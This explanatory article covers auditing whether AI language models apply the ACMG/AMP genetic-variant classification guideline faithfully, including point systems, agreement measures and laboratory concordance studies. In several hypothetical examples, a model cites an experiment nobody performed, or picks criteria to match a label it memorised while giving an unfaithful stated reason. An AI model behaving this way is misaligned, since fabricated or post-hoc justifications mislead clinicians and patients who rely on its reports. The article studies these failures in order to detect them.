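# Auditing whether an AI system applies a written evidence-weighting rulebook faithfully

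## What an evidence-weighting rulebook is and what faithful application means

An evidence-weighting rulebook is a written guideline that lists criteria for evidence, gives each a weight, and defines how the weights combine into a verdict. Professions write such rulebooks so that many people judging similar cases from mixed evidence will reach consistent verdicts. The best-studied example comes from clinical genetics, where laboratories use one to judge whether a difference in a person's DNA causes disease. Language models now apply the same rulebook, which raises the question of whether anyone can check, criterion by criterion, that they apply it as written.

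### The ACMG/AMP guideline

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence, the standard human genome that laboratories compare against. Sequencing one person's whole genome turns up about 3.5 million variants, about 600,000 of them rare or new (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation*). The great majority do no harm. A few disable or alter a protein badly enough to cause an inherited disease such as cystic fibrosis, and the laboratory has to identify those few.

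The rulebook for this task is the ACMG/AMP guideline, *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (2015). ACMG is the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and AMP is the Association for Molecular Pathology. Richards, Aziz and colleagues wrote the guideline for these two US professional bodies. They started from the protocols of eleven laboratories, tested the draft on variants that laboratories had already classified, and revised it after surveys and a workshop. The guideline covers Mendelian disorders, which a change in a single gene can cause, but not mutations that arise in tumours or common conditions such as type 2 diabetes, to which many genes each contribute a little.

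The guideline has 28 criteria. Sixteen support the conclusion that a variant causes disease, and twelve count against it. Each has a code that shows its direction and strength. The first letter is P for pathogenic (disease-causing) or B for benign. The letters after it give the strength: VS for very strong, S for strong, M for moderate, P for supporting, and A for a criterion that is enough on its own to classify the variant as benign. The final number is only a label. PM2, for example, is moderate evidence of pathogenicity, and it applies when a variant is absent from population databases or, for recessive diseases, extremely rare in them. PS3 applies when well-established laboratory experiments show that the variant damages the gene or its product, and BS3 when such experiments show no damage. BA1 applies when more than 5% of the gene copies in a population database carry the variant, which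 is far too common for a rare disease. Other criteria use computer predictions, how the variant and the disease are inherited together in a family, and how closely the patient's symptoms fit the gene.

Some criteria are much more exact than others. BA1 gives a number, but PM2 uses the phrase "extremely low frequency", which Lin and colleagues note laboratories have read as 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%.

The verdict is one of five labels: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Richards and colleagues defined "likely" as more than 90% certain, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. To choose a label, the user counts the criteria that apply at each strength and looks for a matching combination.

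| Label | Combinations that lead to it under the 2015 rules |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 1 very strong, plus any of: at least 1 strong; at least 2 moderate; 1 moderate and 1 supporting; at least 2 supporting |
| | At least 2 strong |
| | 1 strong, plus any of: at least 3 moderate; 2 moderate and at least 2 supporting; 1 moderate and at least 4 supporting |
| Likely pathogenic | 1 very strong and 1 moderate |
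| | 1 strong, plus either 1–2 moderate or at least 2 supporting |
| | At least 3 moderate; 2 moderate and at least 2 supporting; 1 moderate and at least 4 supporting |
| Likely benign | 1 strong benign and 1 supporting benign; at least 2 supporting benign |
| Benign | 1 stand-alone; at least 2 strong benign |
| Uncertain significance | No combination matches, or the pathogenic and benign evidence conflict |

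Most participants at the drafting workshop preferred a points system. The workgroup decided against one because exact points would suggest a quantitative understanding that the science could not yet support. Later authors supplied the points and the probabilities behind them. The workgroup also left room for judgement about how strongly a piece of evidence should count. For example, PM3 concerns recessive diseases, in which both copies of a gene must fail. It applies when the patient's other copy carries a known pathogenic variant. Its default strength is moderate, but a laboratory may raise it to strong after several such observations. An auditor therefore cannot treat every departure from the printed strength as a mistake.

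Laboratories quickly adopted the guideline's five labels, but fewer followed its criteria exactly. In July 2017 the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme that convenes expert panels on genes and variants, invited 365 laboratories to a survey, and 65 replied. Niehaus, Azzariti and colleagues (2019) reported in *A survey assessing adoption of the ACMG-AMP guidelines for interpreting sequence variants* that 62 of these used the five labels. Only 36% used the criteria exactly as written, while 44% followed them roughly and 17% used a modified version that they considered more advanced. Because fewer than one in five laboratories replied, overall adoption may have been lower. *Recommendations for clinical interpretation of variants found in non-coding regions* has since called the guideline the global standard for short variants in rare disease. Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues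 (2026) had 22 software tools to choose from for their *Comprehensive Evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based Variant Classification Tools*. A statement that ACMG (2026) approved in March 2026 still uses the five labels, although curators are already testing a successor to the guideline, as *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* describes.

### A case under the 2015 rules

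Suppose a patient has an inherited disease, and sequencing finds a variant that puts a stop signal early in a relevant gene. The cell then makes a shortened protein or none at all. PVS1, the only very strong criterion, covers such variants, but only if loss of the gene's function is a known cause of the disease. Richards and colleagues give two examples. A new stop signal in *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene, would probably count as pathogenic. A new stop signal in one copy of *MYH7* would not by itself count as a cause of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because altered protein causes the damage there, not missing protein. The user must also check where the stop signal falls, since one close to the end of the gene may leave a protein that still works, and whether the cell makes other versions of the protein that skip the affected stretch.

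Suppose PVS1 passes these tests, and the user then searches the population databases and does not find the variant. Before calling PM2, the user should confirm that the database had good enough sequence data at that position, because a variant can seem absent when the data were too poor to detect it. Absence counts only as moderate evidence, since many harmless variants occur in only one family.

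One very strong and one moderate criterion make the variant likely pathogenic, and one more supporting criterion would make it pathogenic. But some later specifications (more exact versions of a criterion, often for one gene or disease) count absence from databases, PM2, as supporting evidence only. Ye, Wang and Chen (2026) use PM2 at that strength in *OtoVCE*, a system for hearing-loss genes. The 2015 table has no combination for one very strong and one supporting criterion, so using the weaker PM2 with that table would lower the variant to uncertain significance. This could affect the patient's treatment, because Richards and colleagues advise doctors not to base clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance but allow a likely pathogenic one to inform treatment together with other evidence of the disease.

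### The parts an auditor can check

The case passes through several stages, and an error can enter at any of them. In the first, the user gathers evidence by searching particular versions of databases and finding papers. Lin and colleagues reviewed why laboratories reach different labels, and they separate differences in the information each laboratory had from differences in how it applied the criteria and in expert judgement. If two raters disagree about PS3 because only one found the relevant experiment, their disagreement is not evidence of how either reads the criterion. Researchers can remove this source of difference by giving every rater the same fixed set of evidence for the case, called an evidence packet.

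The next step is the criterion call, which decides whether a criterion is met and at what strength. How far an auditor can check it depends on the criterion. *HerediVar and HerediClassify* describes ordinary software that selects 19 of the 28 criteria automatically. It leaves out, among others, the criteria on mutations that neither parent carries, on the patient's symptoms, and on how much more common the variant is in patients than in other people, because no machine-readable data exist for them. Murugan, in *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*, similarly distinguishes criteria that a program can settle from databases and prediction tools (BA1, BS1, PP3) from those that require someone to pull together the literature (PS3, PS4, PP4). An auditor can recompute the call for a database criterion once the threshold is fixed, but has to read the same papers and form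 a judgement for a literature criterion. If that judgement differs from the system's, the auditor may not be sure which is right.

An audit should check separately how strong the system judges evidence to be, because a reader can see correctly that an experiment showed damage and still give it too much weight. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) points out that a large effect does not by itself make experimental evidence strong. Strength also depends on whether the experiment had proper controls, whether anyone repeated it, and whether it reflects the way the disease arises.

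Combining the criteria is the easy part, because once the calls and strengths are written down, a few lines of code can look them up in the table. An auditor still needs to compare the model's label with the result, because a language model can list criteria that add up to "likely pathogenic" and then print "pathogenic".

The last element is the written reason. Richards and colleagues require a laboratory's report to give the evidence behind the classification and cite the references that contributed to it. An auditor can verify that a cited paper exists and contains the result attributed to it. It is harder to establish whether that result led the system to its decision, and the text alone is not enough to do so.

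### Three senses of "right"

A classification can be right in three ways. It conforms to the rulebook if its criterion calls, strengths and label are those the rulebook prescribes for the evidence given. Its justification is faithful if the stated reason is the one the system acted on. The classification is accurate if its label matches the truth about the variant, whatever the rulebook prescribes.

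A language model given the stop-signal case might apply PVS1 and PM2 and output "likely pathogenic", with the explanation that the variant destroys the gene's product and that no population database contains it. Suppose the model had seen this variant labeled "likely pathogenic" in its training data and chose criteria that would produce that label. Suppose also that a laboratory later finds that patients' cells skip the affected stretch and make a working protein, so the variant is harmless. The model's answer conforms to the rules, since nothing in the evidence pointed to the skipping, but its justification is unfaithful and its label is wrong.

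Labels can be wrong even when everyone follows the guideline perfectly. If "likely" means a little over 90% certain, close to one in ten "likely" labels could be wrong. For this reason, in *Taming the genome*, Caleshu and Ashley (2016) describe the labels as points on a spectrum of probability. They add that laboratories using the same rules still disagreed.

Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, tried to measure the gap. They followed 36,808 likely pathogenic classifications made after the start of 2016 in ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories submit their classifications. By July 2019 the laboratories had changed 796 of them: 625 to pathogenic, 165 to uncertain significance and 6 to benign or likely benign. Of the changed classifications, excluding those that became uncertain, 99.1% became pathogenic. If the uncertain ones are eventually resolved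 in the same proportions as uncertain variants usually are, the figure drops to 83.8%, which they regard as a worst case. The 90% target lies between the two. But nearly 98% of the classifications had not changed, and the later labels came from laboratories that were mostly applying the same guideline to more evidence. The study therefore compares early classifications with better-informed ones, which is usually about as close as this field can get to checking them against the truth.

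### Why the label alone is not enough for language models

Classifying one hard genetic variant takes about 80 minutes, according to Murugan, which makes it attractive to hand the work to a model. *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification*, published in *Science Translational Medicine*, reports performance on par with human experts. Doctors are likely to act on a pathogenic label, so a laboratory that uses such a system needs to know what the label is based on. *CGBench* (2025), a test of language models on the genetics literature, found that models often invent or misread results even when they classify the evidence correctly.

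The simplest check is outcome scoring, which only compares the final label or answer with a reference. A criterion-level audit checks each criterion call, its strength and the sum. In the stop-signal case, suppose a model misses PVS1 and instead applies PS3, citing an experiment that nobody performed. One strong criterion plus PM2 is still likely pathogenic, so outcome scoring marks the answer correct, while the audit finds the missed PVS1 and the unsupported PS3. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) scores both the labels and the justification for each criterion.

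### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Both kinds of check require a numerical measure, and the choice of measure can greatly change how the results look. Suppose an expert and a language model each decide whether PS3 applies to each of 100 variants. Both answer yes for 6 variants, only the expert does for 4, only the model does for 2, and both answer no for the remaining 88.

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which the two raters give the same answer, here (6 + 88) / 100, or 94%. It makes raters look more reliable than they are when a criterion seldom applies. A model that always answered no, without reading anything, would agree with this expert 90% of the time.

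Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The expert answers yes for 10% of the variants and the model for 8%. If their answers were independent, both would answer yes in 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of cases and no in 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

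Kappa is much higher in a real case with almost the same percent agreement. In *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, a model sorted 99 people as eligible, potentially eligible or not eligible for an Alzheimer's drug, and it matched the consensus of clinicians in 93.9% of cases. The clinicians put 16, 43 and 40 people in these categories, and the model put 16, 39 and 44. Because the answers are spread across the three categories, chance agreement is only about 38%, and kappa is 0.90.

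Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). On the 100 PS3 calls it is 0.64, practically the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters, missing answers, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose one rater grades the evidence for four variants as supporting, supporting, strong, and strong, and a second rater differs only in grading the second variant moderate. If the four strengths are numbered from 1 (supporting) to 4 (very strong) and disagreement is measured by the squared difference, alpha is 0.87. If the second rater had graded that variant very strong instead, alpha would be 0.20, although percent agreement would still be 75%.

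Kappa and alpha measure agreement without assuming that any rater is correct. Precision and recall take one set of answers as correct, usually an expert panel's criterion calls, which serve as the reference labels. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that match the reference, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the reference's yes answers that the model also gives, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Low precision means that the model reports evidence the experts do not accept, and low recall means that it misses evidence they do accept. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. It excludes the 88 shared no answers, so a model cannot raise its F1 by failing to apply a rare criterion. All three figures depend on the reference. If the experts reexamined the evidence and accepted one of the model's two extra yes answers, its precision would rise from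 75% to 88% with no change in the model.

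## How the criteria become points and probabilities

The 2015 table covers only the combinations it lists, so the stop-signal variant falls to uncertain significance once PM2 counts as supporting. A numerical scale has no such gaps, because any set of criteria has a total. *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) supplied the numbers by testing whether the guideline's combinations can be modeled as a calculation with Bayes' rule. A 2020 follow-up converted the resulting odds into points.

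### Odds for each strength

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence about it. Each piece of evidence has its own odds of pathogenicity: how many times more likely that evidence is if the variant causes disease than if it does not. If the pieces are independent, their odds multiply. With combined odds O and prior P, the probability after the evidence, called the posterior, is

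posterior = O × P / ((O − 1) × P + 1)

The guideline ranks its four strengths but gives no odds for them. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed that the odds for each strength equal the odds for the next weaker one raised to a fixed power, and tried different powers in a spreadsheet. With a power of exactly 2, seven pairs of "pathogenic" combinations and ten pairs of "likely pathogenic" combinations had identical odds. No other power they tried produced more than one such pair. This is because the 2015 table repeatedly accepts two criteria of one strength in place of one criterion of the next stronger level. For example, one strong criterion plus either one moderate or two supporting criteria makes a variant likely pathogenic. Since odds multiply, two supporting criteria equal one moderate criterion only if the odds for moderate are the square of the odds for supporting.

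If very strong evidence has odds V, strong evidence therefore has the square root of V, moderate evidence the fourth root and supporting evidence the eighth root. The combined odds are

O = V^(very strong + strong/2 + moderate/4 + supporting/8)

where each word stands for the number of criteria met at that strength. Benign criteria enter the exponent with a minus sign.

The remaining values to set are the prior and V. Tavtigian and colleagues chose a prior of 0.10. This is about the rate a laboratory would see if a test of several relevant genes found ten variants and one caused the disease. It is also close to the measured rate for several types of variant in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, two genes for hereditary breast cancer. The guideline also implies a lower limit of 10%, because a variant that meets no criteria is classed as uncertain, and a probability below 10% would make it likely benign.

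V then follows from the definition of "likely" as 90% certain. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 81. The weakest likely pathogenic combinations, such as one strong and one moderate criterion, have an exponent of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Setting V^(3/4) = 81 gives V = 81^(4/3), or about 350. Very strong evidence therefore multiplies the odds by about 350, strong by 18.7, moderate by 4.33 and supporting by 2.08.

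Nobody measured these odds; Tavtigian and colleagues worked backwards to them from the table and the guideline's arbitrary 90% figure. Two people told them that the committee had not considered Bayes' rule when it wrote the guideline. The posteriors are a good guide to the relative strength of the combinations, but checking whether nine in ten variants with a posterior of 0.90 cause disease requires follow-up data.

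### The two combinations that do not fit

The guideline gives no probabilities for its outermost labels. Tavtigian and colleagues set "pathogenic" above 99%, "likely pathogenic" from 90% to 99%, "likely benign" from 0.1% to 10%, and "benign" below 0.1%. They then computed the posterior for each combination in the table except BA1. They left BA1 out because the guideline treats it as proof that a variant is benign, whatever the other evidence, and no finite odds can represent proof. Two of the 18 combinations, counting BA1, did not fit the guideline's labels.

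The first combines one very strong and one moderate criterion, such as PVS1 and PM2 at its original strength. The combined odds are 350 × 4.33 = 1,514, and the posterior is 151.4 / 152.3, or 0.994. That is in the pathogenic range, but the 2015 table classifies the variant as only likely pathogenic.

The second is a pair of strong criteria. Their combined odds are 18.7 × 18.7 = 350, which gives a posterior of 35 / 35.9, or 0.975. The 2015 table classifies the pair as pathogenic, although the posterior is below 0.99.

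Changing the prior or V would not help, because the table classifies some combinations with the same exponent differently. Two strong criteria have an exponent of 1, as do one strong and two moderate criteria, yet the table lists the first set as pathogenic and the second as likely pathogenic. PVS1 with one moderate criterion also has the same exponent as one strong criterion with three moderate ones, but the table lists only the second set as pathogenic. Tavtigian and colleagues worried more about the two strong criteria, because overstating the evidence is more likely to harm a patient than understating it. They suggested that laboratories also require one moderate or two supporting criteria, though they thought one supporting criterion, which raises the posterior to 0.988, might be enough.

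The formula also handles conflicting evidence, which is classified as uncertain significance under the 2015 text, without a definition of how strong the conflict must be. PVS1 and two moderate criteria, combined with one supporting benign criterion, still give a probability of pathogenicity of 0.997. Two strong pathogenic criteria combined with one strong benign criterion give 0.675, which is uncertain.

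### From odds to points

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) uses this to replace the odds with whole numbers. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. Benign evidence has the same values, but negative. A total of n points corresponds to odds of 350^(n/8), so each point multiplies the odds by 2.08.

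Each cut-off is the first whole-number point total that crosses a probability bound. The table shows the totals on either side of each cut-off, using a prior of 0.10.

| Total points | Combined odds | Posterior | Label in the 2020 system | Label in draft version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,514 | 99.4% | Pathogenic | Pathogenic |
| 9 | 728 | 98.8% | Likely pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
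| 6 | 81 | 90.0% | Likely pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
| 5 | 39 | 81.2% | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| −1 | 0.48 | 5.1% | Likely benign | Likely benign |
| −3 | 0.11 | 1.2% | Likely benign | Likely benign |
| −4 | 0.053 | 0.6% | Likely benign | Benign |
| −6 | 0.012 | 0.14% | Likely benign | Benign |
| −7 | 0.006 | 0.07% | Benign | Benign |

Totals of 0 and 6 points fall almost exactly on a boundary. According to *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity*, the point system assumes a prior of 0.102, which moves both totals just above their boundaries, to 10.2% and 90.2%.

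The stop-signal variant now has a sensible label at either strength of PM2. It scores 10 points with PVS1 and a moderate PM2, which classifies it as pathogenic, and 9 points if PM2 is only supporting, which classifies it as likely pathogenic.

The change of method alters more labels in some sets of variants than in others. *Evaluation of Bayesian Classification Framework on the Variant Classification of Hereditary Cancer* (Eldomery, Maciaszek and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to the same criterion calls for 2,376 variants from 721 children with cancer. The labels differed for 559 variants, or 23.5%, and kappa was 0.63. The share of uncertain variants fell from 36% to 15%. Both misfitting combinations occurred in real patients. Variants in *BLM* and *POT1* rose from likely pathogenic to pathogenic on PVS1 and one moderate criterion, and variants in *MUTYH* and *MITF* fell from pathogenic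 to likely pathogenic on two strong criteria and one supporting one. All eight variants with PVS1 and a single supporting criterion moved from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

But most of the changes were on the benign side. With a total of −1, 289 variants moved from uncertain to likely benign, nearly all because a computer prediction that they were harmless (BP4) counted as benign evidence. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* found a much smaller effect among variants that ClinGen's expert panels had classified, where 299 of 6,606 labels (4.5%) changed. The panels presumably have fewer variants with only one weak piece of benign evidence.

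If an auditor scores a language model against reference labels from the 2015 table, but the model adds points, some of the errors the auditor counts will come from differences between the two methods, even when every criterion call is correct.

### Why the version matters

The last two columns of the table differ because the draft changed one bound. Laner explains in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* that the Bayesian model required a probability below 0.1% for "benign", while version 4.0 requires one below 1%. At a prior of 10%, −3 points give a probability of 1.2% and −4 points give 0.6%, so the cut-off for "benign" moves from −7 to −4.

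Some sources use other cut-offs. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* applies the 2020 values, in which −1 to −6 is likely benign. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* treats −1 as uncertain and starts "likely benign" at −2. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026) put "benign" at −6 or below. A variant with −6 points is benign on the Mayo slides and in the draft, but likely benign in the two papers. An auditor who does not know which version a system was meant to follow cannot tell whether its label for such a variant is wrong.

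Gene-specific rules can also change the label. Eldomery and colleagues describe an *ATM* variant with 9 points that their laboratory had reported as uncertain, because under the first version of the *ATM* specification, one very strong criterion plus a supporting PM2 was not enough for likely pathogenic. It was enough under the next version, and the laboratory upgraded the variant.

The cut-off at −1 is the most disputed. Eldomery's laboratory had reported 292 of its 321 variants with that total as uncertain. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, more than a fifth of curators disagreed with the resulting label for four of 30 test variants, and three of the four were likely benign on a single point. One point is enough because the prior probability sits at the 10% boundary, so any evidence that a variant is benign pushes the probability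 below it. Such a label can also be easily overturned. Eldomery and colleagues note that a program that assesses only the protein may rate a variant as harmless even though it disrupts the way the cell assembles the gene's message, which could earn the variant the 8 points of PVS1.

### Testing the assumptions

Adding points is valid only if the criteria are independent. Suppose a prediction program gives a variant strong evidence (4 points), and the variant also lies in a part of the protein where harmful changes cluster, which is criterion PM1 (2 points). The total is 6, which corresponds to a 90% probability and makes the variant likely pathogenic. But if the program already used the variant's location to reach its score, PM1 adds no new evidence. The total should then be 4, which corresponds to 67.5% and leaves the variant uncertain.

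*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* warns of this overlap with PM1, and also with PS1 and PM5, which apply when other variants at the same position cause disease. Predictions can also overlap with the population-frequency criteria PM2 and BS1. Using a program that does not take frequency as an input avoids that problem, but overlap in location is harder to remove.

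Double counting can also arise within a family's data. The ClinGen guidance on PP1 and PP4 treats the two criteria as related, since PP1 concerns whether the variant tracks the disease in a family and PP4 concerns how well the patient's symptoms fit the gene. The expert panel for *TP53*, a gene behind a hereditary cancer syndrome, adopted the point system. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* describes a safeguard the panel added to it. BS4 counts against a variant that does not track the disease in a family, and the panel allows it only when a relative has a relevant cancer and lacks the variant. Healthy relatives who carry the variant do not count towards BS4, because they might already count under BS2.

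The fixed prior is a second weak point, which the 2020 paper acknowledges. A later estimate, based on rare variants that change one building block of a protein (missense variants) across disease genes, puts the prior at 4.41%. With that prior and the same odds, 6 points would give a probability of only 79%, and a variant with no evidence at all would fall below the 10% bound for "likely benign". Keeping the 90% bound at 6 points would require odds of about 1,130 for very strong evidence and 2.4 for supporting evidence. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* tested five priors from 2% to 10% and found, as expected, that a given prediction program provided weaker evidence when the prior was lower.

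The 4.41% prior is an average. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* points out that some genes have a much higher or lower share of pathogenic variants, so using a single prior can assign the wrong strength to evidence in those genes. *acmgscaler*, a software package that converts prediction scores into evidence strengths, lets the user enter another prior and recalculates the odds. Most laboratories that simply add points cannot change the prior, because it is built into the cut-offs.

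The third assumption is that criteria of the same nominal strength deserve the same weight. Tavtigian and colleagues took this from the guideline and warned that it might be wrong. There is some evidence that it is wrong for PM5, which applies when a different change at the same position is known to cause disease. The guideline rates PM5 as moderate, but the likelihood ratios measured in *Evaluating the use of paralogous protein domains to increase data availability* suggest that it can count as strong when the known variant has no conflicting reports. The ratios varied a good deal between analyses, so the study is better evidence for measuring the weight than for any particular value.

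### Measuring the weights

Prediction programs are the easiest evidence to calibrate because they score almost every variant of the relevant type. The 2015 guideline allowed them only supporting strength. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, estimated how much evidence three newer programs provide. Using variants that laboratories had already classified in ClinVar, they estimated, for each score, the probability that a variant with a similar score was pathogenic, given a prior of 4.41%. They then found the scores at which this probability reached the level needed for each strength. To be cautious, they used the stricter end of a 95% confidence interval from 10,000 random resamplings of the data.

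The table gives their ranges for AlphaMissense, one of the new programs, and REVEL, an older one the same group had already calibrated.

| Points | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
| +3 | 0.879–0.931 | 0.972–0.989 |
| +2 | 0.773–0.878 | 0.906–0.971 |
| +1 | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 |
| 0 | 0.291–0.643 | 0.170–0.791 |
| −1 | 0.184–0.290 | 0.100–0.169 |
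| −2 | 0.053–0.183 | 0.071–0.099 |
| −3 | 0.017–0.052 | 0.070 or less |
| −4 | 0.016 or less | Not reached |

AlphaMissense's developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564, but a score of 0.60 earns no points on the calibrated scale. A language model that applies PP3 at that score because AlphaMissense labels the variant "likely pathogenic" has made an error, which an auditor can find by looking up the score on the calibrated scale. The default cut-off for ESM1b, another of the three programs, also falls short of supporting strength.

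The ranges held up fairly well on ClinVar variants from the following year. Every program met the required likelihood ratios, except that some older ones missed them for the 3-point ranges. Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including unrepresentative data, variation between genes and possible circularity. Circularity is a real concern because laboratories may have used similar programs to classify the variants that now serve as the standard.

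ClinGen also recommends that a laboratory choose one program in advance, either for all genes or for each gene separately. Otherwise a user could consult several programs and report the one with the most convenient score. An auditor can check whether the system followed this rule only if the system records which program it was supposed to use.

*Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification* applies the same formula to laboratory experiments that test many variants of a gene at once. The points again come from the logarithm of a likelihood ratio estimated from data. But most criteria still have the weights the 2015 committee agreed on.

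### Does "likely pathogenic" mean 90%?

If the weights were right, about nine in ten variants just above the 6-point boundary would be pathogenic. Harrison and Rehm's ClinVar data are too incomplete to confirm that, but their breakdown by type of variant gives some evidence about the weights. Among likely pathogenic variants that laboratories reclassified, 88.7% of those expected to destroy the gene's function moved up to pathogenic, compared with 71.1% of missense variants.

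The odds model offers a plausible explanation, which is that the "likely pathogenic" label covers variants with very different chances of causing disease. Many of the first group would have had PVS1 and one moderate criterion, which the 2015 table calls likely pathogenic although the posterior probability is 99.4%. A missense variant could get the same label with one strong and one moderate criterion, at a posterior of 90%. Another, simpler explanation is that a variant with PVS1 and one moderate criterion needs only one supporting criterion to become pathogenic under the 2015 rules, so a little more evidence will often move it up.

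Sherloc, a separate points-based framework for classifying variants, provides a more direct test of whether totals behave like odds. If they do, the logarithm of the ratio of upgrades to downgrades should rise steadily with a variant's total. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* reports a strong correlation between that logarithm and the total (r² = 0.95). Because Sherloc has its own criteria and weights, the result supports adding points in general more than the particular values in the ACMG/AMP system.

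### What recomputing the total can catch

A program should add the points, because people make addition errors. Laner's slides include a variant classified as "likely pathogenic" on the basis of PM3, PM2 and BP4. With PM2 at supporting strength, the total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, far below the 6 required. The corrections on the same slide give one moderate and three supporting criteria a total of 4 points in one place and 5 in another. The correct total is 5, though the variant is uncertain at either total.

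*acmg-points*, a free calculator on PyPI, does this. It takes a list of criteria with their strengths, applies both the 2020 points and the 2015 table, and flags any disagreement between them. An auditor could run it on a language model's list of criteria to catch a wrong sum, a wrong cut-off or a label from the wrong version of the rules.

The 2015 table's rule on contradictory evidence has two readings, so an audit has to choose one. For example, a variant might meet PS1 (strong pathogenic), PM1 (moderate pathogenic) and BS1 (strong benign). It is uncertain if any conflict makes a variant uncertain, but likely pathogenic if a conflict counts only when the benign criteria would be enough for a benign label by themselves. The point system gives 4 + 2 − 4 = 2, which is uncertain. Version 4.0 will need a more elaborate check, because ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft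 data format, caps the points from each group of evidence and rounds fractions down.

The calculator does not check whether two criteria may be used together. For example, it will add PVS1 and PM4, although both can describe the same damage to a protein. A list of forbidden pairs would not catch every overlap, because whether a prediction score overlaps with PM1 depends on how the prediction program works, and a list of codes does not contain that information.

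A correct total also doesn't show that the criteria suit the disease. Eldomery and colleagues found a variant that cuts short the protein made by *POLE* and scores 12 points, enough for "pathogenic", but their laboratory reported it as uncertain for the inherited bowel condition linked to that gene.

The calculation does not detect wrong criterion calls. If a model misses PVS1 for the stop-signal variant and instead applies PS3 based on an invented experiment, PS3 and a moderate PM2 give 4 + 2 = 6 points, which is correctly labeled "likely pathogenic". The correct calls, PVS1 and a moderate PM2, would have given 8 + 2 = 10 points and the label "pathogenic".

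## How consistently experts apply the same rulebook

Simple code can check a total, but to check the criterion calls behind it, an auditor must compare them with other calls, usually from experts. Several studies have measured how often experts agree when they apply the ACMG/AMP guideline. Specialist laboratories often gave the same variant different labels, although discussion resolved most of the differences.

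### The 2016 test

*Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) tested the guideline on 99 variants covering all five labels. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Each laboratory classified its variants twice, once by its own method and once by the guideline. When laboratories gave a variant different labels under the guideline, they discussed it by email or telephone.

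Before discussion, the laboratories fully agreed on only 34% of the variants. Amendola and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in agreement between the guideline and the laboratories' own methods. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.70 with the guideline (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.74) and 0.77 with the laboratories' own methods (0.73 to 0.80). After discussion, the laboratories agreed on 70 of the 99 variants (71%).

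When a laboratory applied both its own rules and the guideline, the two labels matched in 275 of 347 comparisons (79%), with an alpha of 0.91. The label therefore depended more on the laboratory than on the method. In 48 of the 72 mismatches, the guideline's label was closer to uncertain significance, mostly because laboratories more readily called variants benign or likely benign under their own rules.

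When an AI system is compared with one expert, the fair benchmark is how often pairs of experts agree, not the 34% figure. That figure counts a variant only if three laboratories, or all nine, chose the same label. If each of three laboratories independently has a 70% chance of choosing the most common label, all three will choose it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, but any given two will both choose it 49% of the time. The AI system has only one label to match, so its percentage can be far higher than 34% even if it is no more reliable than the laboratories.

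The study may also exaggerate how much laboratories disagree in everyday work. Caleshu and Ashley noted that it was unclear how the laboratories had selected the variants, and that a preference for difficult ones would have lowered agreement. They thought the 17% disagreement rate then found in ClinVar might be a better overall estimate. In their own clinic, the team disagreed with the testing laboratory on 20% of 578 variants. *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) adds that the nine laboratories had not yet adopted the guideline in routine work, and that most of the variants were in genes they did not usually test.

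### Later studies and misquoted rates

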